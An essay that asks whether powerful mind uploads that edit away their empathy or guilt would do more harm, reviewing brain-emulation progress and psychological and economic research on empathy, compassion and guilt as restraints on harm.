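# Whether removing empathy or guilt would make powerful uploads more dangerous

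## Uploads, moral emotions and what would count as more dangerous

An upload is a human mind copied from a brain and run as software. Nobody has made one, but philosophers and futurists have argued for decades about how uploads would behave, and part of the worry is how they might change their own minds. A person who feels pity for someone, or guilt about a plan, has to live with the feeling or give up the plan, but an upload might be able to delete the feeling. An edit is a deliberate change an upload makes to its own emotions or motives.

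Suppose an upload directs a large organisation that owns a remote settlement of four thousand people. After reviewing the accounts, the engineering reports and the alternatives, the director has concluded that the settlement must close. Most of the residents will cope with the move, but some who are old or ill will not. The director has read the residents' letters and sat through the public meeting. For months, each time it has opened the closure order, it has pictured one particular woman on her porch and closed the file. The director can also change its own emotional settings, and it knows roughly which one is holding it back. It could turn that setting down, sign the order the same day and, it tells itself, turn the setting back up afterwards.

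Whether the edited director would do more harm than the one who could not sign depends on what effect the pity had. It may have protected four thousand people from a ruthless decision, or it may only have spared the director some discomfort.

### What an upload is

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes an upload as a mind that was originally human and now runs as a program on a computer. It is also called a whole brain emulation, or em. Many writers expect a destructive method to come first. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes one that involves freezing a brain, recording it layer by layer, and loading the neurons and their connections into a computer model. Chalmers thinks the result could well be conscious but is unsure whether it would be the same person. We can assess how dangerous an upload would be without settling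 either question, because the harm to other people would come from its actions. If every artificial neuron responds just as the original did, the upload will act as the person would have acted.

Whether an upload has any guilt to remove depends on what kind of copy it is. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the inner causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A simulation like that might also produce remorseful sentences without having anything that restrains its actions. An emulation would reproduce whatever restrains actions in a human brain,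 so there would be something to remove.

Software can also run faster than a brain. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousandfold speedup, one calendar day holds nearly three years of subjective time, and an edited director could make many decisions before anyone outside had finished objecting to the first. But such speeds depend heavily on hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues, in a web summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about ten billion billion operations a second, and they name memory and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Early uploads might run at close to human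 speed. Even then, small differences would add up, since, as Sotala points out, a mind running 10% faster gains more than a month every year.

Copying matters because large-scale cruelty normally needs many people, and some of them may refuse. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines one saved state copied billions of times to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, with a fresh copy replacing each old one before its loyalties can drift. Any edit to the saved state would appear in every copy. The number of copies would depend on the available hardware. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could hijack enough personal computers to run 12,000 copies of itself, but assumed that the mind needs only 10^13 operations a second. For an upload, the same paper cites a likely range of 10^18 to 10^25, and at those figures the stolen machines could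 not run even one in real time. So an upload would probably multiply on hardware that somebody had paid for, and its power would depend on money and law, much as a human executive's does.

Backups make an edit seem safe to try because the old self is saved, but someone has to want to restore it. Sotala raises this problem in connection with wireheading, where a mind alters itself so that it seems to be reaching its goals when it is not. In the example, an upload gets rid of its stress about dying friends by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. A mind in that state may no longer want to be repaired. The director's edit is less extreme because it leaves the director's beliefs about the settlement accurate, but a director without guilt may also see no reason to reinstall it.

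The settlement case also assumes that an upload has access to its own mind's workings. In practice, an upload would not come with labelled emotional settings. A mind has to understand its own architecture to know which changes are sensible, and Sotala warns that uploads may find this hard if science has not yet understood the brain they came from. Shulman considers cruder edits that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, and expects most of them to leave the upload impaired or mentally ill. Trying the changes on large numbers of copies and deleting the failures could get around this, but it selects for whatever the tests measure, and a test of productivity would not detect a missing conscience. The clean removal of a single emotion is therefore an assumption, and real first attempts would probably remove some neighbouring emotions too.

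### Brain emulation in 2026

Human brain emulation is still a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses only for small animals. The largest human sample at that resolution was about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) have since reported a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, but they say that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain remains out of reach. A map must also be turned into a working simulation. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model built from a fly's wiring steering a simulated body towards food, stopping to groom and then feeding. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon acknowledges that learning,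 hormonal changes and internal state are largely missing. Outside researchers doubted how much the fly's wiring contributed to the behaviour, since a University of Washington team had trained a network based on a worm's wiring to walk the same sort of fly body. Eon's own head of engineering agreed, in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the model was not a full copy of a fly. A Stanford project announced in November 2026 aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but it relies on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, and its feasibility is in question, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024. The median guess for the first human emulation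 was around 2125, and the median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to build an emulation was about 40%.

Eon's fly lacks hunger, arousal and hormones, which matter to emotion because they change how an animal responds to the same event. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain models in general still mostly omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits behave. A human upload built the same way might already have damaged feelings before it edited anything.

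Every claim about what an upload would do, edited or not, is an inference from human beings: ordinary people in experiments, people whose moral feelings were always weak, and people who lost those feelings to injury or disease. These inferences assume that uploading copies a person faithfully. They also go beyond the evidence, because disease does not remove one emotion and leave the rest intact, and none of these people had a backup or could run a thousand copies of themselves.

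### The moral emotions

A driver turns across a cycle lane without checking the mirror and knocks down a cyclist. She lies in the road with a broken wrist, crying out.

The driver can tell that the cyclist is in pain and guesses, from the child seat on her bicycle, that she is also worrying about who will collect her child from nursery. This is *cognitive empathy*, the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels. It doesn't require warmth, and good fraudsters have plenty of it. If the driver's stomach lurches and their own wrist seems to ache because hers does, that is *affective empathy*, which means feeling something of what another person feels because they feel it.

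*Empathic concern*, also called compassion or sympathy, is a warm concern for her welfare. The driver wants her to be all right, and kneels down and rings for an ambulance. Concern need not involve sharing her pain. The paramedic who arrives later may care a great deal about her and still have a steady pulse. *Personal distress* is the driver's own discomfort at the sight and sound of her. It can look much like concern from outside, since either may make a person go pale or help. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what would end the feeling. Driving away would ease much of the distress but not the concern, because she would still be hurt.

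A bystander on the pavement could have all of these. Only the driver would feel *guilt*, the painful sense of having done wrong, because the driver is the one who did not look. If it turned out that the cyclist had ridden through a red light and that looking would not have helped, the guilt might fade while the driver still ached for her. Guilt felt after the act, as at the roadside, is retrospective. It can also be anticipatory, as when the driver, late for work a week later, is tempted to skip the mirror again and feels a twinge at the thought. *Shame* is a painful judgement on the self as a whole. A guilty driver thinks about the turn, while an ashamed one thinks "I am a worthless, careless person", which may have very little to do with the cyclist.

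### What "more dangerous" means

An edited upload is more dangerous, in the sense that matters here, if it is likely to do more serious harm to others, in expectation and given its power, than the same mind would have done unedited. Write H for the serious harm it does to others and P for its power, meaning its speed, copies, money and authority. The claim is then

E[H | edited, P] > E[H | unedited, P]

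with the same mind and the same P on both sides.

The comparison has to involve the same person, with and without the edit, and equal power in both cases. A kind person who had deleted guilt might still be safer than a tyrant who had deleted nothing, but this would show only that it matters whom one uploads. Similarly, an unedited upload with ten thousand fast copies could do more damage than any living person, but the copies would be the reason. An edit might also help an upload gain power, if rivals who hesitate lose out to it. The comparison deliberately excludes this separate route to harm.

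"In expectation" means weighting each possible harm by its probability. In an invented example, an unedited director hurts about 100 people a decade through indecision and misplaced softness, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per decade of doing something monstrous to 100,000 people. Its expected toll is 100 + 10 = 110. The edit cuts the toll from indecision and softness to 20 but raises the chance of the monstrous act to 1 in 100, so the expected toll becomes 20 + 1,000 = 1,020. The edited director is about nine times as dangerous, but in 99 decades out of 100 it would appear to be the better director, so a long clean record would be weak evidence that the edit was safe.

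A comparison of edited and unedited minds has to count the harm caused by hesitation. Out of pity, the director might delay closing a settlement of four thousand people. If engineering reports show that the dam above it is failing, each month of delay keeps the residents in danger, and an edit that gets the closure order signed may save lives. If the settlement merely loses money, the same delay may be the only thing giving the residents time to find an alternative. The director's reluctance could feel identical in both cases. Whether an edit makes a mind more dangerous depends on how that mind would act across all the decisions it is likely to face, and the feeling that blocks one closure order presumably affects many other decisions.

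### Three different edits

"Removing empathy or guilt" covers at least three operations, and each would make the director a different sort of mind.

The upload could remove shared distress, the painful part of affective empathy. Reading the letters would then no longer upset it. It would still want the residents to do well, and might spend more on their new housing because it could now bear to think about them. It would still balk if it came to believe that the closure broke a promise.

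Removing concern goes deeper. The director would no longer value the residents' welfare for its own sake, and would consider it only as far as law, reputation or some principle gave it a reason to. If this edit left the shared distress in place, the director would still suffer when the residents suffered, but it would not care about them and could relieve its own distress by avoiding news of them.

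If the director lost only its capacity for guilt, it could weep for the woman on the porch and still sign an eviction it knew was unjust. Philosophers disagree about whether judging the eviction unjust would motivate it to refuse.

In everyday talk, "no empathy" may mean the first edit or the second. It rarely means the loss of cognitive empathy, which the director needs to negotiate with anybody. The most obvious human comparison, the psychopath, adds to the confusion because psychopathy combines callousness and lack of guilt with an impulsiveness that no upload would want to install. The traits targeted by the three edits may also overlap in a brain. Some of the driver's guilt probably draws on concern for the cyclist, and if so, the second edit would remove part of what the third was meant to remove. Even so, evidence about one edit cannot simply be applied to another. For example, a finding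 that sharing people's pain does little to stop anyone from hurting them would not show whether deleting guilt is safe.

The director also may not know which of the three keeps making it shut the file. It could find out by testing the edits on copies of itself, but the first edit that leads a copy to sign the order may not be the mildest.

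## How far affective empathy restrains harm

The director didn't sign a closure order because it felt pity. Psychologists have two accounts of how such a feeling could protect other people. In one, seeing a victim's distress stops the person causing it. In the other, feeling warm concern for someone makes a person want to help them. The accounts involve different feelings, so an edit might remove one kind of protection and leave the other.

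### Distress as a brake

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that humans have a violence inhibition mechanism, modeled on the way a dog that is losing a fight can end it by exposing its throat. In people the signal would be a sad or frightened face, or a cry. According to the review *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder*, the theory has at least two stages, in which the attacker perceives the distress and then breaks off. Some direct evidence comes from four- to seven-year-olds, among whom a victim's sad expression generally ends the attack, according to *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties*.

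Blair's later work gives learning a larger part. *Responding to the emotions of others* (2005) treats sad and fearful faces as unpleasant in themselves, like a loud bang. If a boy hits his sister and her face crumples, seeing it is a small punishment. After this has happened enough times, the mere thought of hitting her is unpleasant. *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* places this learning in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that links events to good or bad outcomes. The amygdala passes the expected outcome to a region behind the forehead that uses it in deciding what to do.

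If Blair is right, adults react to a distressed face in the moment and also have learned aversions to whole types of act. An upload that switched off the reaction would keep the aversions, at least at first. They might fade, though, since animals commonly lose a learned fear once the unpleasant consequence stops occurring.

Blair also argues that emotional and cognitive empathy depend on partly separate brain systems, which suggests that an edit might remove the first without the second. But people with damage to the amygdala are often bad at recognising fear in faces, and about half have trouble recognising sadness. An edit meant to remove only the feeling could therefore also make the director worse at noticing when someone is upset.

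Affective empathy may also fail to restrain harm when the incentive to cause it is quite modest. The review *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a 2020 experiment in which a rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet, one of which also shocked a rat next door. The rats learned to press the harmful lever less, but their reluctance shrank when it gave three pellets and the harmless lever gave only one. Rats are not people, but the settlement gives the director a stronger incentive than two extra pellets gave the rats.

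Whether empathy inhibits harm also depends on what triggers it. Blair separates the response to faces and voices from the response to a plain statement such as "Adam just lost his house". Most of the evidence for inhibition concerns faces, but executives do most of their harm through documents. The director in the example saw no face and had to imagine one, by picturing the woman on her porch. A less imaginative director would have had no distress cue to respond to, and might have signed in the first week without editing anything.

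### Concern as a reason to help

The other account is the psychologist Daniel Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which holds that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. The disagreement is over that ultimate goal, since nobody disputes that people who feel concern help more. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) describes the rival view as the claim that all such help is egoistic, meaning that people relieve someone's suffering to get something for themselves, most simply an end to their own discomfort.

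Batson and four colleagues published the best-known test in 1981. Each participant, a female student, watched another student, Elaine, on what she believed was a live video link. Elaine tried to memorise numbers while receiving electric shocks at random. She reacted badly, and explained that as a child she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked whether the participant would take Elaine's place for the remaining trials.

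The researchers varied how easy it was to leave. In the easy-escape condition, a participant who declined could go home, having already seen all she had to see. In the hard-escape condition, she would have to stay and watch Elaine take the rest of the shocks. They also varied concern, by showing each participant a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests either resembled her own or did not. The percentages who volunteered to take the shocks were:

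| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the participant (low concern) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the participant (high concern) | 91% | 82% |

Even when leaving was easy, nearly all the women who felt concern offered to take the shocks, which suggests that their concern was more than a discomfort they wanted to escape. The women who felt little concern mostly helped only when they would otherwise have had to keep watching. Each cell had only eleven women, so one different choice would change a percentage by nine points. But In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments using the same logic have had consistent results.

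A second experiment in the 1981 paper compared distress and concern more directly. The researchers gave participants a dummy pill and told some that it would cause warm feelings, so that they attributed those feelings to the pill and thought they mainly felt distress at Elaine's plight. They told the others that it would cause distress, so that these participants thought they mainly felt concern for her. In the first group, 33% helped when escape was easy and 75% when it was hard. In the second group, 83% helped when escape was easy and 58% when it was hard.

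Critics proposed other egoistic explanations. The concerned women may have expected to feel guilty if they left. Seeing Elaine suffer may have made them sad, so they helped to cheer themselves up, or they may have looked forward to sharing her relief. They may also have come to see Elaine as partly themselves, which is hard for Batson to rule out because the experiment raised concern by making her similar to them. Batson's group responded to some of these explanations with new experiments. In one, participants learned that most people before them had declined to help, which gave them a good excuse to do the same, but those who felt strong concern still tended to help.

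When judging an edit, it matters a good deal whether people helped Elaine out of guilt. If they did, a director that deleted guilt might abandon her while still feeling sorry for her. Whether the motive was ultimately selfish matters little, as long as she got help.

Another objection is that going home is not an escape, because participants take the memory with them. In 2009, Stocks, Lishner and Decker tried to address this by leading some participants to expect that they would soon forget what they had heard about a person in need. Participants who felt strong concern helped about as much either way. The set-up is slightly contrived for humans, but an upload might be able to delete the memory or the feeling. Deleting the feeling would be an easier escape than any offered in these experiments. If the Elaine results carry over, a director moved mainly by its own distress would be tempted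 to do so. A director moved by concern should see that the edit does not itself help the residents, though it might still make the edit if it believed they would be better off as a result.

The experiments measured whether people would volunteer to take Elaine's shocks for her. None of the participants was hurting her, whereas the claim about uploads is mainly about whether they would do harm in the first place. Evidence on whether empathy restrains people from doing harm comes largely from questionnaires and criminal records.

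### How strongly empathy predicts aggression

People with less empathy are more aggressive, as we would expect if empathy restrains harm, but only slightly. Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014), in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, pooled 106 results from adults in the community, students and criminals. The overall correlation was −0.11, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation. The correlation was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression. The researchers called the relation surprisingly weak and pointed out that many treatment programmes for violent offenders are built around empathy.

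Results for young people are similar. *Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits* (Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) combined 192 results from children and adolescents and found correlations between empathy and aggression of −0.06 to −0.26, depending on the type of each.

Studies find that offenders fall further below non-offenders in cognitive empathy than in affective empathy. *The relation between empathy and offending* (van Langen, Wissink and colleagues, 2014) compared the two groups across 38 studies and 6,631 people. The gap, measured as d, the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups, was 0.43 for cognitive empathy and 0.19 for affective empathy. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), a much larger analysis, found that antisocial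 groups scored 0.43 below others on cognitive empathy and 0.11 below on affective empathy, though people high in psychopathy showed the opposite pattern. Offenders therefore most noticeably lack the kind of empathy that an upload would keep. This may partly reflect who gets caught, since people who are good at reading others are presumably better at avoiding arrest.

Assume that empathy and aggression scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of −0.11. About 53 or 54 of every 100 people in the less empathetic half of a population would then be in the more aggressive half, compared with 46 or 47 of every 100 in the more empathetic half. An empathy score therefore predicts whether someone is in the more aggressive half only slightly better than chance. Vachon's *Development and validation of the affective and cognitive measure of empathy (ACME)* puts empathy's share of the variance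 in aggressive behaviour at 1%. If we picked one offender and one non-offender at random, the offender would have the lower affective empathy about 55% of the time and the lower cognitive empathy about 62% of the time.

But "more dangerous" was defined by serious harm, and serious harm comes from the extremes. A correlation of −0.11 means that people whose empathy is two standard deviations below average, roughly the bottom 2%, are on average only 0.22 standard deviations more aggressive than the mean, a difference too small to notice in everyday life. The difference matters more among people whose aggression is at least three standard deviations above the mean. If aggression scores followed a bell curve, about 1.3 in every thousand people with average empathy would be that aggressive, compared with about 2.6 in every thousand of the low-empathy group, or twice as many. Real scores don't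 follow a neat bell curve, so the exact ratio means little, but a weak correlation can still hide a real difference in rare and serious acts.

### Why the relation is so weak

The correlation may be weak because most of these studies asked people how empathic they are, and people flatter themselves or don't know. Vachon and colleagues called the field's reliance on a small number of questionnaires a limitation. But ordinary measurement noise can't explain much of the weakness. If the empathy scale had a reliability of 0.8 and the aggression measure 0.7, both unremarkable values for questionnaires, correcting for them would only raise the correlation from 0.11 to about 0.15.

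A more serious version of the complaint is that questionnaires measure the wrong thing, and that bodily responses would be a more accurate measure. *Is There Really a Relationship Between Empathy and Aggression?* (Gantiva, Cendales and colleagues, 2021) recorded the activity of the frowning and smiling muscles, sweating and heart rate of 30 aggressive and 30 nonaggressive people as they looked at pictures of social scenes. The groups differed significantly only in cognitive empathy, not in their bodily responses. With 30 people per group, the experiment would have missed a difference as small as the one in the surveys more than 80% of the time, so it cannot show that affective empathy is irrelevant. But it is evidence against a large effect hidden by dishonest answers.

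Newer questionnaires produce stronger correlations between low affective empathy and aggression. Camara, Sel and colleagues (2025), in *Direct and indirect effects of interpersonal callousness on aggression through empathy*, gave several scales to 109 young adults, mostly students, and found correlations of 0.35 to 0.59. One of the scales also asks about pleasure in other people's pain. Vachon and Lynam included these questions because they thought older questionnaires measured indifference but not active cruelty. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* similarly argues that a low score on an ordinary empathy scale reflects the absence of a response, and that predicting hostile behaviour may require measuring hostile responses.

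That may well explain the weak correlations, but it does not make the larger ones a better guide to the edit. An upload that deleted affective empathy would become indifferent to other people's pain, but would not start to enjoy it. One item on the newer scale is "It's funny to see people get humiliated", and unsurprisingly, people who agree with it also shout at others to get their way. Another is "I feel awful when I hurt someone's feelings", which measures guilt at least as much as empathy. The older scales may be a better guide to what indifference alone does.

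Even those scales mix things that an edit might separate. Researchers often measure "affective empathy" with questions about empathic concern, as Camara and colleagues did in part, so a score can't show whether sharing pain or caring about it restrains harm. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers describe a small study that tried to separate the two by giving 150 adolescents questionnaires on three kinds of empathy. Sharing other people's feelings did not by itself predict less aggression once the researchers accounted for the other two kinds. That fits the Elaine results, and if it holds up, an upload that removed only shared distress would lose little restraint.

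Another explanation is that the surveys include hardly anyone with no empathy. Most people score near the middle, so the surveys provide little evidence about the very low end. Including offenders helps somewhat, but van Langen and colleagues found that their affective empathy is fairly ordinary too. The relation with aggression is stronger when researchers measure a wider emotional deficit. Ritchie and colleagues also looked at callous-unemotional traits, which include lack of guilt and shallow feeling as well as lack of concern, and found correlations with aggression of 0.30 to 0.37, or roughly 9% to 14% of the variance. Low empathy combined with little guilt seems to be worse than low empathy alone, although people with all these traits may also differ from others in ways the questionnaires didn't measure.

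Empathy can also cause aggression, which would weaken its average restraining effect. In an experiment described in *Empathy, target distress, and neurohormone genes interact* (2014), some people who were made to feel empathy for one person gave that person's rival more hot sauce to eat.

The most important explanation is probably that restraints overlap. A man who feels no pity for his neighbour may still leave him alone because he would feel guilty, has a job to lose, or is simply calm. Aggression seems to have at least as much to do with temper as with pity. *Emotion Regulation and Aggression* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) pooled 171 studies covering 252,605 people and found that aggression had a correlation of 0.25 with difficulty in controlling one's emotions and 0.33 with harmful habits of handling emotion. An upload with no empathy but an even temper would lack one of the most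 common reasons people have for hitting others.

When restraints overlap, a powerful one can look weak in a survey. Suppose that pity, guilt and fear of punishment would each independently stop a certain terrible act nine times out of ten. A person with all three commits the act on 1 occasion in 1,000. A person without pity commits it on 1 in 100, ten times as often. If 2% of the population lack pity and a researcher observes everyone on one such occasion, the correlation between lacking pity and committing the act would be about 0.04, and a reader might understandably conclude that pity hardly matters.

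The example is invented, and its result depends on its assumptions. If fear of punishment alone stopped the act every time, removing pity would change nothing and the correlation would be zero. A weak correlation is therefore compatible with either possibility: pity may be nearly useless, or it may be one of the main things that keep people safe. Which is closer to the truth depends on a mind's other restraints, and an upload powerful enough to ignore the police has fewer of those than most people.

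### From low empathy to none

For these reasons, it is risky to estimate what removing empathy would do from differences between people who have some. The simplest method is to extend a straight line through the data, but there is no evidence that the relationship stays linear beyond the range of the data. If having no empathy were like being four standard deviations below average, a correlation of −0.11 would predict an increase in aggression of 0.44 standard deviations, which would be modest in one person but more worrying in a thousand copies.

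Surveys of the normal range of empathy are poor evidence of what would happen if empathy were removed entirely. Empathy might be like vitamin C. Among people who all eat some fruit and vegetables, intake hardly predicts who has bleeding gums, yet a sailor who gets none for a few months develops scurvy. Similarly, if Blair's brake needs only a faint signal to work, nearly everyone in a survey has enough, and the differences between them don't matter until the signal disappears. Or empathy might be like the appendix, which varies in length without much consequence and which people get along fine without. The surveys would look about the same in either case. The lowest questionnaire score doesn't mark a complete absence of empathy either, because a respondent who answers "does not describe me well" to every item about tender feelings may still flinch at a scream.

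The surveys also compare different people, while the claim about uploads compares one person before and after a change. Someone who has had little empathy since childhood may never have acquired the learned aversions that Blair describes. The edited director keeps the aversions it learned before the edit, so in that respect it starts out safer. But a person who has always had little empathy has had decades to find other ways of staying out of trouble, such as following rules closely or listening to a spouse. The director could always rely on empathy before the edit, so it may never have needed to develop these alternatives.

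## What guilt does, and what is lost without it

A director that felt no pity might still refuse to sign the closure order. Suppose it promised the families who moved to the settlement that the place would stay open for twenty years, and only twelve have passed. It could feel nothing when it pictured the woman on her porch and still feel that closing the settlement would wrong her. Guilt would then protect the residents, as pity did before.

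### Before and after a wrong

Guilt protects other people mostly by preventing harm. *Who Is Trustworthy?* (Levine, Bitterly and colleagues, 2018) calls the tendency to anticipate guilt *guilt-proneness*. Someone who would feel terrible about taking credit for a colleague's work doesn't take it, and so never has that feeling. How often a mind feels guilty is therefore a poor measure of how much guilt restrains it. An upload whose records showed that it had felt guilty only twice in a year might conclude that it could do without the emotion, even though anticipating guilt may have kept it from harming others many times.

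Guilt prompts repair after a wrong. It concerns a specific act, as *Shame Withdraws, Guilt Corrects* notes, so there is a particular thing to put right. A director that felt guilty about moving residents into damp flats would want to fix the damp. But *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* points out that guilt may also lead to self-punishment, which would not help the residents.

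People also learn from guilt. They are less likely to repeat something that hurts to remember, and a person who feels guilty when punished is more likely to change than one who feels only anger. A director that had lost guilt but still cared about the residents would learn from mistakes that hurt them, because it would mind that they were hurt. It would probably learn less from breaking a promise if things happened to turn out well.

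Finally, guilt can show others that a person is safe to deal with, but this depends on how well they can see it.

### A model of guilt

The economists Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, give a precise version of the idea that guilt deters. They say that one player lets another down if the other ends up with less than they expected. Any part of the shortfall that the first player could not have prevented doesn't count. With *simple guilt*, a player chooses as if their utility were

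u = m − θG

where m is the player's own payoff, G is the amount by which they let the other person down, and θ (theta) is their sensitivity to guilt. If θ is 0, the player cares only about money. If θ is 1, letting someone down by a pound is as bad as losing a pound.

Suppose a trustee holds 20 that came from somebody else's investment, and the investor expects 10 back. Returning the 10 leaves the trustee with 10 and no guilt. Keeping everything gains another 10 but costs 10θ in guilt. Suppose also that keeping everything carries an expected penalty of 3, such as a 30% chance of a fine of 10. The trustee's utility is then:

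| Sensitivity to guilt | Returns 10 | Keeps all, expected penalty 3 | Keeps all, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| θ = 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| θ = 0 | 10 | 17 | 20 |

With the penalty in place, the trustees with θ of 1.2 and 0.8 both pay, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. A very powerful trustee might face no penalty, because nobody could catch it or enforce a fine. Then only the trustee with θ above 1 would still pay.

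The effect of deleting guilt therefore depends on both the mind and its circumstances. When the penalty is 3, deleting guilt turns either of the honest trustees into a cheat. With no penalty, it does the same to the trustee with θ of 1.2 but makes no difference to the one with 0.8, who would keep the money anyway. That trustee cheats because power has removed the penalty, so the edit does not make them "more dangerous" as defined here. An expected penalty above 10 would make all three pay, with or without guilt. Deleting guilt therefore does the most harm when the upload is strongly conscientious and nobody can punish it, and strongly conscientious people are the ones one would most want to upload.

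In this example the trustee gains what the investor loses. If a breach gained the trustee 30 and cost the investor 10, θ would have to exceed 3 to prevent it. Someone running a large organisation probably faces such lopsided temptations more often than most people do, so a conscience strong enough for ordinary life may be too weak for the job even if it is never edited.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe *guilt from blame*, in which a player's guilt depends on how much the victim thinks the player meant to let them down. In their example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal it. Suppose θ is 1.5 for both. If Ann has simple guilt, stealing alone gains her $2 but causes guilt equivalent to losing $3, so she leaves the money. If she minds only Cleo's blame, she can expect Cleo to find the money gone and not know which of them took it. Half the blame then falls on Bob,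 Ann's guilt is equivalent to losing only $1.50, and she gains by stealing. With a hundred equally likely suspects, θ would have to exceed 100 to stop her. A resident whose heating contract disappears may have no idea which of a thousand copies of the director cancelled it, so a mind restrained mainly by blame could become more harmful by copying itself.

The formula doesn't specify whether guilt restrains people by being painful. Battigalli and Dufwenberg note that a player may never find out how much the other person expected, so the utility in the formula describes how the player chooses, not what they later feel. For a human the distinction hardly matters, but an upload could delete its guilt after the act. If it holds back only because it foresees months of feeling bad, knowing that it could end the feeling in an hour would weaken its restraint now. If θ instead measures how much other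 people's losses count in the decision itself, being able to delete the guilt later gives the upload no reason to cheat.

### Testing the model

The model implies that people will be more generous when they think others expect more of them. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, found evidence for this in an experiment with pairs of players. If the first player trusted the second, the second could either accept $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six, or take more and leave the first with nothing. In one version, second players who chose to roll thought, on average, that first players expected 54% of second players to roll. The average was 40% among those who chose not to roll.

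This could happen without any guilt, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A generous person may assume that everybody expects generosity, in which case the generosity causes the belief. To rule this out, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, told people what their partners expected. In one experiment, 84 students divided 120 Swedish kronor between themselves and a stranger, after reading the stranger's guess about how much people would give on average. The strangers did not know that anyone would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The correlation between guess and gift was −0.075. In a trust game with 88 usable pairs it was 0.085, and in a repeat of the die game with 44 pairs it was −0.071.

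Together, these results give a correlation of about −0.01, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. A strong general tendency to live up to expectations would have shown up.

One reply is that a stranger's private guess doesn't create much of an obligation. If a man privately expects his neighbour to give him a car, the neighbour does nothing wrong by keeping it. Disappointing an expectation probably feels wrong only when the expectation is reasonable and both sides know about it, and a promise is the surest way to meet those conditions. Ellingsen and colleagues did not let their players make promises. Another reply is that the average could be near zero because people react in opposite ways. Some may give more when a lot is expected of them, while others may enjoy surprising someone who expected little.

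The Swedish students still gave away 24% of the money on average, the trustees returned 43%, and 61% of the second players chose to roll. Something other than expectations made them do it. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest a taste for sharing, or pride and shame. It could also have been guilt about doing less than they thought they owed, which the formula leaves out. The worked example still holds if the 10 is what the trustee believes it owes the investor, regardless of what the investor expects. On that reading, Ellingsen and colleagues' results are evidence against one account of what people feel guilty about, but they offer little evidence on whether guilt restrains people.

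People may feel guilty about letting others down rather than about lying as such. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) argue that this "simple guilt" can explain the main pattern in an earlier experiment on lying. They argue that it can also explain why a poker player who never lies elsewhere is happy to bluff, since nobody at the table expects the truth and so nobody is let down. If they are right, a powerful upload could avoid guilt without editing itself, by teaching people to expect nothing from it.

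### Guilt and conduct

People prone to guilt do behave better outside economists' games. In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) measured guilt and shame in 476 jail inmates soon after they arrived, interviewed 332 of them a year after release, and checked the arrest records of 446. The more prone inmates were to guilt, the less likely they were to reoffend in that year. Shame had no such overall effect because it had two opposing effects. Inmates who felt ashamed tended to blame other people, and those who did reoffended more, but shame otherwise made reoffending less likely.

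*The relation between self-conscious emotions and delinquency* (Spruit et al., 2016) combined 25 studies and also found a negative correlation with delinquency, of −0.278 for guilt and −0.130 for shame. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, about 59 of every 100 people in the less guilt-prone half of a population would be in the more delinquent half, compared with 53 or 54 for low empathy and aggression. The difference is larger at the extremes. People two standard deviations below average in guilt would be about six times as likely as average people to be at least three standard deviations above the mean in delinquency, compared with twice as likely for empathy and aggression. The comparison is rough because delinquency includes theft and vandalism as well as violence. On this evidence, though, I would expect an upload that deleted guilt to lose more restraint than one that deleted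 affective empathy.

Children show something similar. Psychologists often ask a child how a person would feel after doing something wrong, such as stealing another child's sweets. *The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior* (Malti and Krettenauer, 2013) reviewed 42 studies and found that children who expected emotions such as guilt behaved less antisocially (d = 0.39) and somewhat more helpfully (d = 0.26).

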